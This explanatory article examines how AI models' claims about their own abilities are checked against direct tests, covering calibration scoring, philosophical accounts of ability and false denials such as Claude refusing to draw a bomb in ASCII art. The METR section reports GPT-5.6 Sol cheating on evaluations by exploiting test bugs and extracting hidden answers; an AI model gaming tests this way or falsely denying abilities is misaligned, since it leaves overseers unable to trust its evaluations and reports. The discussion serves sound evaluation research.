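# Checking what AI models say they can do against direct tests

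## What does an AI claim when it says it can or cannot do something, and how is the claim scored?

Large language models learn from large bodies of text to produce more text, and they run inside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When people ask these assistants to write software, draw, calculate or operate computers, the answer often includes a capability claim, which is a statement about what the model can do. The claim can be in words, such as "I can't draw that" or "I can fix this bug", or it can be a probability, such as a 70% chance of finishing a job. A direct test checks the claim by setting the model the task under stated conditions and scoring the result. This works only if the claim is definite enough to be right or wrong, and neither of the two quoted claims is.

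### What the two sentences leave out

When a model says "I can't draw that," it is unclear which task it means. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's older models, giving this sort of answer when a tester asked whether it could make pictures out of keyboard characters. The model could not produce an image file, but it could arrange slashes and brackets into a cat, so its denial was true of one kind of drawing and false of the other. The word "search" is ambiguous in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no internet access in these trials, sometimes "searched" the code-hosting site GitHub by listing repositories without looking anything up, and sometimes replied that it could not search. Either answer can be consistent with what the model can do, depending on whether "search" means listing repositories or looking them up.

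When an AI says "I can fix this bug", "I" could refer to a bare model, a coding agent or a deployed product. A bare model takes in text and puts out text. A coding agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can open files, run commands and try again after an error. What a deployed product can do also depends on what its maker has switched on or blocked. The system making the claim may also differ from the system the claim is about. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with an engineer who wants to know the chances that a coding agent will fix an error in a login service before she gives it the task. She gets an estimate of 72% from a second agent that runs on the same model but is only allowed to read the code, so the estimate is about a system with more tools than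 the one that produced it.

Whether a claim holds also depends on the test conditions, above all the number of attempts. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave models 32 independent attempts at each of 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Tmax-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, succeeded on 55.1% of single attempts, but on 84.0% of the tasks at least one of its 32 attempts succeeded. So for many tasks, "it can do this" is true if someone can pick out a successful attempt, but it is a poor guide for anyone who will run the agent once. In an extreme case, another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved a task from a second, harder set once in 32 attempts. Whether that counts as being able to do the task depends on what the answer is for.

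A fully specified claim is something like "this model, in this scaffold, with these tools and one attempt, will complete this task with probability 0.7." Because the probability is given before the attempt, it can be scored as a forecast.

### Unable, not permitted, unwilling

A negative claim has a further ambiguity, because "can't" in ordinary speech also covers "may not" and "won't". von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted thousands of refusals in public training data and split them first into those two kinds. Under "cannot" they put four reasons:

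- the model lacks the channel, for instance any means of producing an image
- it lacks the skill, as with a very hard calculation
- the request makes no sense
- information is missing, as when a user asks for a repair to some code and forgets to supply the code

Only the lack of skill is clearly a limit of the model. A missing channel is a limit of the product, which the maker can remove by attaching an image generator. The last two are not evidence about ability, since nobody could repair code they have not seen.

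Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, further divide the "should not" side. They classify refusals by whether the model says it is unable to comply, says the provider's rules don't permit it, says it is unwilling because the request is wrong, or gives no reason. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited policy, 1% claimed inability and 23% gave no reason. Models therefore rarely claim inability when they refuse openly harmful requests. This is weak evidence about ordinary requests, where there is less to object to and more that a model might be unable to do. In another 2% of all responses, an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked the request, which is a limit of the product rather than a statement by the model.

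The three senses call for different checks. The right check for "unable" is to set the model the task. For "not permitted", one would look at the operator's instructions, and for "unwilling", one can ask for the same operation on a harmless subject. But the senses overlap. von Recum and colleagues describe a user who asks a text-only model for a graphic picture, which the model should not make and could not make anyway. Both schemes also sort refusals by the stated reason, which may not be the real one. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, said it was unable to draw bombs after acknowledging that it could draw cats.

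### Before the attempt and after it

In much of the research on what models know about their own performance, the model answers a question and then states how likely the answer is to be right. For example, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reported 88% confidence on average in the answer option they favored. A model giving such a number is judging finished work. The number is a claim about ability only if the model gives it before there is any work to inspect. The distinction matters because a model might do a task badly and still be good at spotting its own bad results, or do it well and be a poor judge of them.

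The login error shows the difference between forecasting success and judging finished work. The first agent gave a 72% chance of success before anyone had written code. A second agent, which watched the work, said 78%. A third read the finished patch and said 92%, and a fourth, told to look for bugs, still said 85%. The patch failed, so all four estimates were too high, but only the first was a forecast. The third agent was judging a finished patch, and its error may have had more to do with reading code than with writing it.

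Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) describe an easily copied form of the basic procedure in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Their first experiment used 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection. They showed the model each problem and told it not to solve it. They warned that it might have to solve the problem later and that failure would have very serious consequences, then asked it to reply with only a percentage, its chance of succeeding in "a single attempt". In a separate prompt, they asked the model to solve the problem. They then compared its estimate for each problem with whether its solution worked.

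Reasoning models complicate forecasting because they write out hidden reasoning before they reply. On a short problem, that reasoning can contain the entire solution, so the forecast may describe an attempt already made. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero in this experiment. The forecast then concerns the model without the reasoning it would normally do, which changes the conditions of the claim. Longer jobs avoid the problem because a model can't complete a job that takes dozens of commands in its hidden reasoning alone. Kaddour and colleagues instead let the forecasting agent read the project's files but blocked it from running or changing any code.

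One run yields only a yes or a no, and repeated runs tell more. On a terminal task about authentication, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success and then failed 32 times out of 32. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, gave the same 88% for the same task and succeeded 26 times, or 81%. The identical sentence was nearly right from one model and badly wrong from the other. (Even 32 failures do not quite prove inability, since a better prompt or scaffold might have got the model through, whereas one honest success proves the task is within reach.)

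### Scoring the forecasts

**Overconfidence** is a model's average forecast minus its success rate. Suppose a model forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on each of five tasks and solves three, then forecasts 0.7 on each of another five and solves one. Its average forecast is 0.8 and its success rate is 4 out of 10, or 0.4, so its overconfidence is 0.4. A negative value would mean that the model succeeded more often than it forecast.

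That figure does not depend on which tasks got the higher forecasts. **Discrimination** is how well forecasts separate the tasks a model solves from those it fails, and the usual measure is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of solved tasks with forecasts at or above it against the same share of failed tasks. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give a value of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

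In the example there are four solved tasks and six failed ones, hence 24 pairs:

- Three solved tasks at 0.9 against four failed tasks at 0.7 make 12 pairs in the right order, worth 12 points.
- Three solved tasks at 0.9 against two failed tasks at 0.9 make 6 ties, worth 3.
- One solved task at 0.7 against four failed tasks at 0.7 makes 4 ties, worth 2.
- One solved task at 0.7 against two failed tasks at 0.9 makes 2 pairs in the wrong order, worth nothing.

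The AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Ties like these are common in real data because models tend to answer in round numbers. In one set of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91.4% of the figures non-reasoning chat models gave were multiples of 5%.

AUROC is noisy on small samples. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues could place one model's value only somewhere between 0.50 and 0.75. AUROC can also be high merely because some tasks are easier than others. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. This works for confidence reported during the work, but not for a single forecast made from the task description, which is the same for every attempt. Such a forecast can only separate easy tasks from hard ones, so a high AUROC doesn't show whether the model used any information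 specific to itself.

**Calibration** is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the tasks it forecasts at 0.7 succeed. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures the mismatch. To calculate it, one groups the tasks by forecast, finds the absolute gap between average forecast and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The example model succeeded on 60% of the tasks it forecast at 0.9, a gap of 0.3, and on 20% of those it forecast at 0.7, a gap of 0.5. The groups are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.4.

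The ECE equals the overconfidence figure only because the model's forecasts were too high for both groups of tasks. Had the forecasts been 0.2 for the first five tasks and 0.6 for the second five, their average would have matched the model's success rate, and its overconfidence would have been zero. Its ECE would still have been 0.4, and its AUROC would have been 7/24, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

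The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which is 1 if the task was solved and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the task was solved and 0.81 if it failed. For a forecast of 0.7, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49. The squared errors for the ten tasks sum to 3.70, so the Brier score is 0.37.

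Now take a forecaster that says 0.4 every time. Its Brier score is 0.24, a good deal better, although it cannot tell any task from any other. The reason shows when one splits the score into its parts. With the tasks grouped by forecast,

Brier score = calibration penalty + base uncertainty − credit for separation

Base uncertainty depends only on the success rate, so it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for any forecaster on these tasks. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap, (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The credit is the average squared distance of each group's success rate from the overall rate. The group rates, 0.6 and 0.2, are both 0.2 away from 0.4, so the credit is 0.04. The model's score is 0.17 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.37. The constant forecaster has no penalty and no credit, so its score is 0.24. The model's forecasts contain some useful information, but their inflation raises its score by about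 four times as much as that information lowers it.

Anyone who knew the model's record could remove the inflation by reading every 0.9 as 0.6 and every 0.7 as 0.2.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7, as stated | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 and 0.2, after correction | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |

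The correction keeps the tasks in the same order, so AUROC does not change, and the corrected forecasts score better than the constant one. The last row looks better than it should because it uses the results of the same ten tasks it is scored on. In practice, the correction has to come from earlier tasks and may fit later ones less well.

Real data follow much the same pattern. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 choices by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in a placement task. The confidence figures came from the model's internal probabilities for choices it made, so they are not forecasts, but the arithmetic is the same. Raw confidence averaged 0.973, which was 0.438 higher than accuracy. Recalibration changed that gap to −0.003 and lowered the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271. AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference well within the noise. *Fact-Checking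 with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports AUROC separately because calibration does not capture ranking.

The claims "I can answer this question" and "I am good at this kind of question" need separate scores, because accuracy on one does not guarantee accuracy on the other. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B's confidence was better calibrated than that of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But when seven skills were ranked by each model's average confidence, the smaller model's ranking was more accurate.

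### What hangs on the numbers

The most immediate use of these forecasts is deciding what to delegate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut's companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), models this as contract work, where success earns a reward and failure carries a cost. If both are one dollar, accepting a contract makes money on average when the chance of success is above one half. Someone who relied on the example model's stated numbers would accept all ten tasks, win four, lose six and end two dollars down. Someone who corrected the numbers would accept only the first five and end one dollar up. The constant forecaster, which had the better Brier score, would decline everything and earn nothing. The post also applies the calculation to GPT-4.1's actual forecasts, with half the contracts within the model's ability. Using its stated numbers, the model accepted every contract and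 broke even. With a corrected threshold, it earned about 10 cents a contract, compared with 50 cents for a model with perfect forecasts.

The other use is judging how dangerous a system is. Anthropic notes that its safety measures rely on accurate measurement of what models can do, so a model that wrongly says it lacks a harmful ability could be left without the safeguards it needs. A model that accurately forecasts its own success can also be more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues describe an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack, where a failed step may expose it. An agent that can predict which steps will fail can skip them.

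## Why does a passed test settle more than a failed one?

A capability claim can be positive or negative, and the model that made it can pass or fail the test. Each of the four combinations permits a different conclusion.

| | The model passes | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| It said "I can" | The claim holds for the conditions tried. Only more attempts will show how reliably. | The claim is in doubt for the conditions tried, and more so with each further failure. It may still hold with another prompt or better tools. |
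| It said "I can't" | The claim is false, provided the success was genuine. | The result fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because other conditions remain untried. |

One recognizable cat was enough to refute Claude 3 Sonnet's claim that it couldn't draw, because the claim implied that every approach would fail. If the cat had been unrecognizable, the tester could still have asked for a different animal, shown the model an example, or requested ten cats and kept the best. A failed test therefore doesn't refute a model's claim that it can do something until the tester has tried these alternatives.

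A passed test settles more than a failed one when "can" means "can do this at least once." If it means "can do this every time," one failure refutes the claim and no number of passes proves it. Someone who plans to leave an agent running unattended needs to know whether it succeeds every time, while someone worried that a model might help with a cyberattack needs to know whether it can succeed at all.

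### What "able" means

On the most prominent philosophical account of ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, and it explains why a refusal is no evidence of inability, since someone who refuses hasn't tried. But there are well-known counterexamples in which someone would do the thing if she tried and yet isn't able to, and others in which she is able to but would fail if she tried.

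Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red candies. The man would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it. He passes the conditional test, which asks whether he would succeed if he chose to act, and still seems unable to take the candy. The opposite problem arises when a good golfer misses an easy putt. She fails the test because she tried and missed, yet she surely has the ability to make putts like that one.

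A defender of the analysis can reply that the golfer lacked only a specific ability, meaning that she wasn't in a position to make that putt on that occasion. She kept her general ability, just as a trained tennis player still has the general ability to serve when she is miles from a court. Similarly, an AI model that fails a test may have the general ability but lack something it needed to use it in that test.

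A rival account treats ability as a kind of possibility, on which someone can do a thing if she does it in at least one possible situation of the right kind. If that were correct, every success would prove an ability, because whatever happens is possible. Anthony Kenny objected that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without being able to hit it. He also pointed out that he could pick a red or black card from a face-down pack on request, but had neither the ability to pick a red one on request nor the ability to pick a black one. If ability were mere possibility, the first ability would imply at least one of the other two.

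Romy Jaster's more recent "success view" accounts for both the golfer and the darts player. In its simplified form, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The golfer meets this standard by usually succeeding, while the darts player almost never succeeds and so doesn't meet it. The definition doesn't specify what proportion is sufficient or which situations are relevant, so anyone who tests a model has to decide both.

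### Inability takes more to prove

Wang (2026) argues in *A Logic of Inability* that inability deserves study as a concept of its own because safety guarantees depend on it. For example, a container for a dangerous system is trustworthy only if the system is unable to get out. Wang works in Coalition Logic, a formal theory of what groups of agents can bring about. A group can ensure an outcome if it has at least one joint action that works whatever everyone else does. It is unable to ensure the outcome if, for every joint action it could take, the others have a response that would defeat that action.

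Wang defines inability as the negation of ability, so the new operator adds no expressive power, but it makes the difference in the burden of proof easy to see. A single action that works is enough to prove ability, while proving inability requires ruling out every action, which for a language model would mean every text it might produce under every prompt. Wang also distinguishes inability from failure, because a group may have a winning action and not choose it.

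Some of the logic's laws suggest how to design a test for inability. If a group can't ensure an outcome, no part of the group can, and a group that can't ensure an easy goal can't ensure a harder version of it. So if tools and human helpers count as members of the group, a tester who wants evidence of inability should test the best-equipped system on the easiest version of the task. Failure there would also be evidence that the bare model can't do the task and that neither can do harder versions, but failure by the bare model would be little evidence about the equipped system. In practice the inference is less secure, because a badly built scaffold can make a model perform worse than it would alone.

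### Applying this to machine-learning models

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed across instances of the task when they are best explained as aimed at it. These conditions include the prompt, the procedure for choosing each next word and the surrounding software.

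A passed test settles more than a failed one because a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. A failure under one set leaves open whether it would succeed under another. The success must be reliable, which rules out cases like a darts player who hits the target by luck. Outputs that weren't attempts at the task don't count, whether they happened to be right or wrong. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models literally try to do things. They suggest checking instead whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

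For example, suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. If the user changed 23 to 24, a model that was adding would answer 58, while one that was following the instruction would still answer 57.

In this procedure, a tester runs many instances of a task under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds at the rest under any of the sets. If it does, the model has the ability. If it doesn't, the conclusion that it lacks the ability is less secure, because the definition of ability covers all possible conditions and a tester can only try several. The verdict also gets weaker as the tester discards more outputs.

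Harding and Sharadin argue, for example, that training a model to refuse requests for hate speech mostly changes how often the model tries to produce it, so the ability remains and a clever prompt can bring it out. Similarly, a perfect content filter would take the ability away from the product but not from the model inside it, just as a crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile although it wouldn't break if struck.

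Lehrer's candy example is a problem here too. If training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, though it seems more natural to say that the model has lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and mention a possible fix, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would bring about the result. Another approach treats abilities as dispositions to succeed when trying, but *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that it has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis. For current models the difficulty is largely theoretical, since prompts that get around such training are common.

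### How many failures are enough?

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer, and concludes that one failed item is an observation rather than a diagnosis. What counts as evidence against an ability matters especially when someone keeps a running record. Troquard (2021), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, sets out a logic for such records, in which a system regarded as able keeps that status until a disconfirmation, then loses it until a new confirmation. Troquard leaves it to the user to define a disconfirmation. If one failed attempt counted, an unreliable model's recorded abilities would change from one run to the next.

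Repeated failures are more informative, and it is possible to calculate how much more. Suppose a model fails all of n attempts, and that each attempt has the same unknown chance p of success, independent of the others. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
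|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

After a long run of n failures, the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate is close to 3/n. After only five failures, the model could still succeed almost half the time. Even a 1% success rate, which is still possible after 300 failures, could matter if the task is dangerous and easy to retry, because someone who tried 500 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

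Failures are much stronger evidence against a forecast success rate than against the claim "I can". Qwen3.5-9B's 32 failures on the authentication task are compatible with a success rate of one in twelve, but they rule out anything near the 88% it had forecast. If that forecast had been right, the chance of even two failures in a row would have been about 1 in 70.

A pass settles more than a failure because "can", in its weak sense, means only that the success rate is above zero. A single pass in 32 attempts shows that, even though the 95% lower bound on the rate is about 0.2%. The formula itself treats passes and failures alike. Five passes out of five give a lower bound of 55%, and five failures give an upper bound of 45%. These bounds apply only to the conditions tested. Sixty failures with a poor prompt limit the success rate for that prompt, and a better one could raise it.

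### The scoring rule can decide the verdict

Models often succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so a tester who wants a yes or a no needs a rule for combining attempts. An any-correct rule counts the model as able if at least one attempt succeeds. A majority-correct rule requires more than half to succeed. Here is how often each rule would call a model able after five independent attempts:

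| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | At least three successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would usually count as able under the any-correct rule and unable under the majority rule. In five attempts, it has about an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5) and about a 16% chance of three or more. More attempts widen the gap. With 25 attempts, the same model would pass the any-correct rule more than 99.9% of the time and the majority rule less than 2% of the time.

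If the 30% model says "I can do this", it will usually look accurate under the any-correct rule and overconfident under the majority rule, even though its behavior is the same. The any-correct rule suits someone who can pick out a successful attempt, such as a programmer with reliable tests, while the majority rule suits someone who can't. Reporting the success rate would let readers apply either rule.

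### When a pass is misleading

The any-correct rule also makes it easy to pass by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, but a 10% chance of being right at least three times. A single success is convincing only if it would be very unlikely by chance, as with a working program hundreds of lines long.

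Repetition exposes luck, but it doesn't expose memorized answers, which will be right every time. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had largely memorized a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers use to test causal reasoning. They also describe the case of BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as saying yes when the two sentences shared enough words, and its performance fell on examples built to defeat them. In both cases the remedy is to use new questions, on which the suspected shortcut would give a different answer from the ability. (If a model will only ever meet questions it has memorized, recall may be all its user needs, but that is a narrower ability than the one the test was meant to measure.)

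Cheating is a harder problem, because a capable model can find ways to pass that the tester didn't foresee. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

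METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. The estimate of the model's ability then depended on what to do with those attempts:

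| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate of the model's ability puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Counting an attempt that ends in cheating as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have succeeded if it had worked honestly. But counting the attempt as a success credits the model with solving a problem that it avoided.

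Discarding the cheating attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, since those outputs weren't aimed at the task. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Transformer reports that the tasks take people a day at most, so both larger estimates also extrapolate well past any task the model attempted.

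METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the results don't reflect the model's tendencies alone. They do establish that GPT-5.6 Sol can find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment.

METR still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is reasonable, but METR inferred it from general progress, and the direct test couldn't have supported it alone. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

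### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI had to make a similar judgment in August 2026 about Astra, a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal.

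OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that Astra had done well enough in preliminary evaluations that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. This is weaker than claiming that Astra had the capability. To rule it out, OpenAI would have needed good reason to think that Astra would fall short under all realistic conditions, including with prompts and tools its evaluators hadn't tried. No number of failed attacks can establish that on its own.

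OpenAI had nevertheless placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level, presumably because they fell further short of the threshold. If a model fails at every stage of an attack, a better prompt is unlikely to close the gap, but if it completes most of the stages, a small improvement might be enough. The evidence for inability therefore gets weaker as a model approaches the threshold, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

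As a precaution, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, before the capability had been proven or ruled out. By August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, after further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra did meet it, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

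## Why do models say they can't when they can, and can when they can't?

Showing that a model can't do something takes many failed attempts under varied conditions. Yet assistants say "I can't" in ordinary conversation without having tried, and some of these denials are false. Models also claim abilities they clearly lack.

### A cat but not a bomb

Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* has some of the clearest examples of false denials. The tester asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw various things in ASCII art, which is made from keyboard characters. The tester began each prompt with "Morality aside" and told the model that it didn't have to draw anything. Only the thing to be drawn changed from one prompt to the next.

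The model said it could draw a cat, a mango, a person skiing and a cute puppy with its tongue out, but not a bomb, death, tear gas or a demonic half-starved zombie puppy. Its denials were sweeping. When asked about the bomb, it said it couldn't draw "using ASCII characters or any other medium", although it had drawn the cat without being told to.

About three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects split this way, and none split the other way. The lack of opposite splits is more telling, because a model that was merely unsure whether ASCII art counts as drawing should sometimes have agreed to draw the bomb and said it couldn't draw the cat. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of pairs, so we can't calculate how likely this pattern would be by chance.

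Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about searching GitHub also depended on the subject, which changed how strictly the model interpreted the ambiguous word "search". The model listed repositories for "delicious fish", "robins singing" and the biblical story of Job, but said it couldn't search for "rotten fish", "robins fighting" or the biblical story of the rape of Dinah. It accepted "maggot lifecycle" but not "maggots chowing down", so the animal alone didn't cause the refusal.

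The last case involved an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) that could operate a computer. For hours, new instances had edited spreadsheets and browsed Wikipedia. The tester then asked a fresh instance to find photos of the tester online, and it replied that it couldn't access the internet. When the tester asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, it offered to demonstrate. Other instances had hit the Firefox icon almost every time, but this one clicked on the text editor next to it. The failure seemed to confirm the denial, but the denial may have caused the failure, or the model may have just misclicked.

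Anthropic selected these examples and makes no strong claim about how often such denials happen or why. The models are also old, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't show the ASCII effect.

### Refusals phrased as inability

The model may have learned to turn down unpleasant requests, often by saying "I can't." If so, whether it says this should depend on the subject of the request rather than the operation involved, as it did with the drawings. A stronger test would be to ask the same questions of a version of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse. If that version said it could draw the bomb, refusal training would be the likely cause of the denial.

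Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested are newer, and they claimed inability in only about 25 (1%) of nearly 2,500 refusals of harmful requests. This "capacity-based" class includes refusals that cite missing access, tools or knowledge, or the model's lack of a body, feelings or personhood. A bare "I can't help with that" presumably doesn't count, because it gives no reason. But Li and colleagues sent requests, while Anthropic asked a question about ability, which almost forces the model to claim that it can or can't. Repeating Anthropic's paired questions on current models would be a better check on whether the habit has gone.

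*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (TK Lee, 2025) proposes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a model to deny abilities it still has. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people prefer. If its answers on a sensitive subject keep earning low rewards, the model may stop attempting them and say it can't answer. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which a person or animal stops trying after repeatedly finding it has no control.

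The evidence comes from one 86-turn conversation in Korean that Lee had with an unnamed commercial model. The model analyzed the prospects of AI hiring startups at length. When Lee asked about its own provider, it said it had no internal documents and no basis for a judgment. Lee pointed out the contrast, and the model conceded that from outside it was "an obvious inconsistency".

This is weak evidence, because the two tasks may not have been equally feasible. A model can judge a startup market largely from public information, but it may have no evidence about whether its provider trained it to push users toward a more expensive service, which was one of the things Lee asked. Lee also deliberately pressed the model about its contradictions, and models tend to agree with users who press them, so the model's concession is weak evidence too.

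Lee then fitted a mathematical model in which refusals become more likely as "alignment pressure" exceeds "competence". But Lee estimated a separate value of this gap for each of the 86 turns, from only 86 labels, and chose the amount of smoothing partly to give probabilities that looked reasonable. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the theory. Lee doesn't claim to have found the cause or to have shown that the pattern extends to other users and models. In a fairer test, researchers would ask for the same analysis of the provider and a rival, using comparable documents and fresh conversations, and then swap the company names.

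### Other explanations

A false denial may also be a self-description the model picked up in training. The text that models learn from includes many statements about what AI assistants can't do, some about earlier systems. Claude 3 Sonnet's denials read like a stock paragraph, with almost the same opening sentence whether the subject was a bomb, death or tear gas. Even when the subject was "two friends", the model first said it could make ASCII art and ended by saying it couldn't.

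The stock paragraph probably supplied the words and the subject affected whether the model used them, since the paragraph alone doesn't explain why the model answered differently about the cat and the bomb. To isolate the effect of old self-descriptions, a tester could ask about a recently added ability, using only neutral subjects, and see whether the denials stop when the prompt correctly states what the model can do.

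Ambiguity explains the GitHub answers better than it explains the drawings, where the prompt named the medium. A tester could test the GitHub case by replacing "search" with "list the repositories you remember". If the denials about rotten fish disappeared, the ambiguous word would be at least part of the cause. Anthropic suggests that the ambiguous word "physically" may have made Claude 3 Sonnet unsure of its abilities, and the subject of the drawing may then have swayed its answer.

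The model may also be uncertain about its tools. A fresh instance with control of a computer can't determine whether the machine is online until it tries to connect. If this is the cause, telling the model which tools it has should stop it from denying that it can use them, and an unpleasant subject should not make denials more common.

Researchers can't use the model's own account to decide which explanation is right, because its accuracy is in doubt. Anthropic treats the denials as unfaithful explanations, meaning the reason the model gives isn't the real cause of its answer. The better method is to change one feature of the prompt at a time and see which change removes the denial.

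### How an unneeded tool produces false denials

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, did this with harmless questions. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They put each question to six models twice, once with no tool and once with an unnecessary tool from the same subject, which the models were free to ignore. For example, a question about the capital of Australia came with a tool for looking up data about places.

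| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with an unneeded tool | Used the unneeded tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Overall, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Llama often called the tool needlessly, while Flash-Lite seldom called it and mostly declined to answer. For example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

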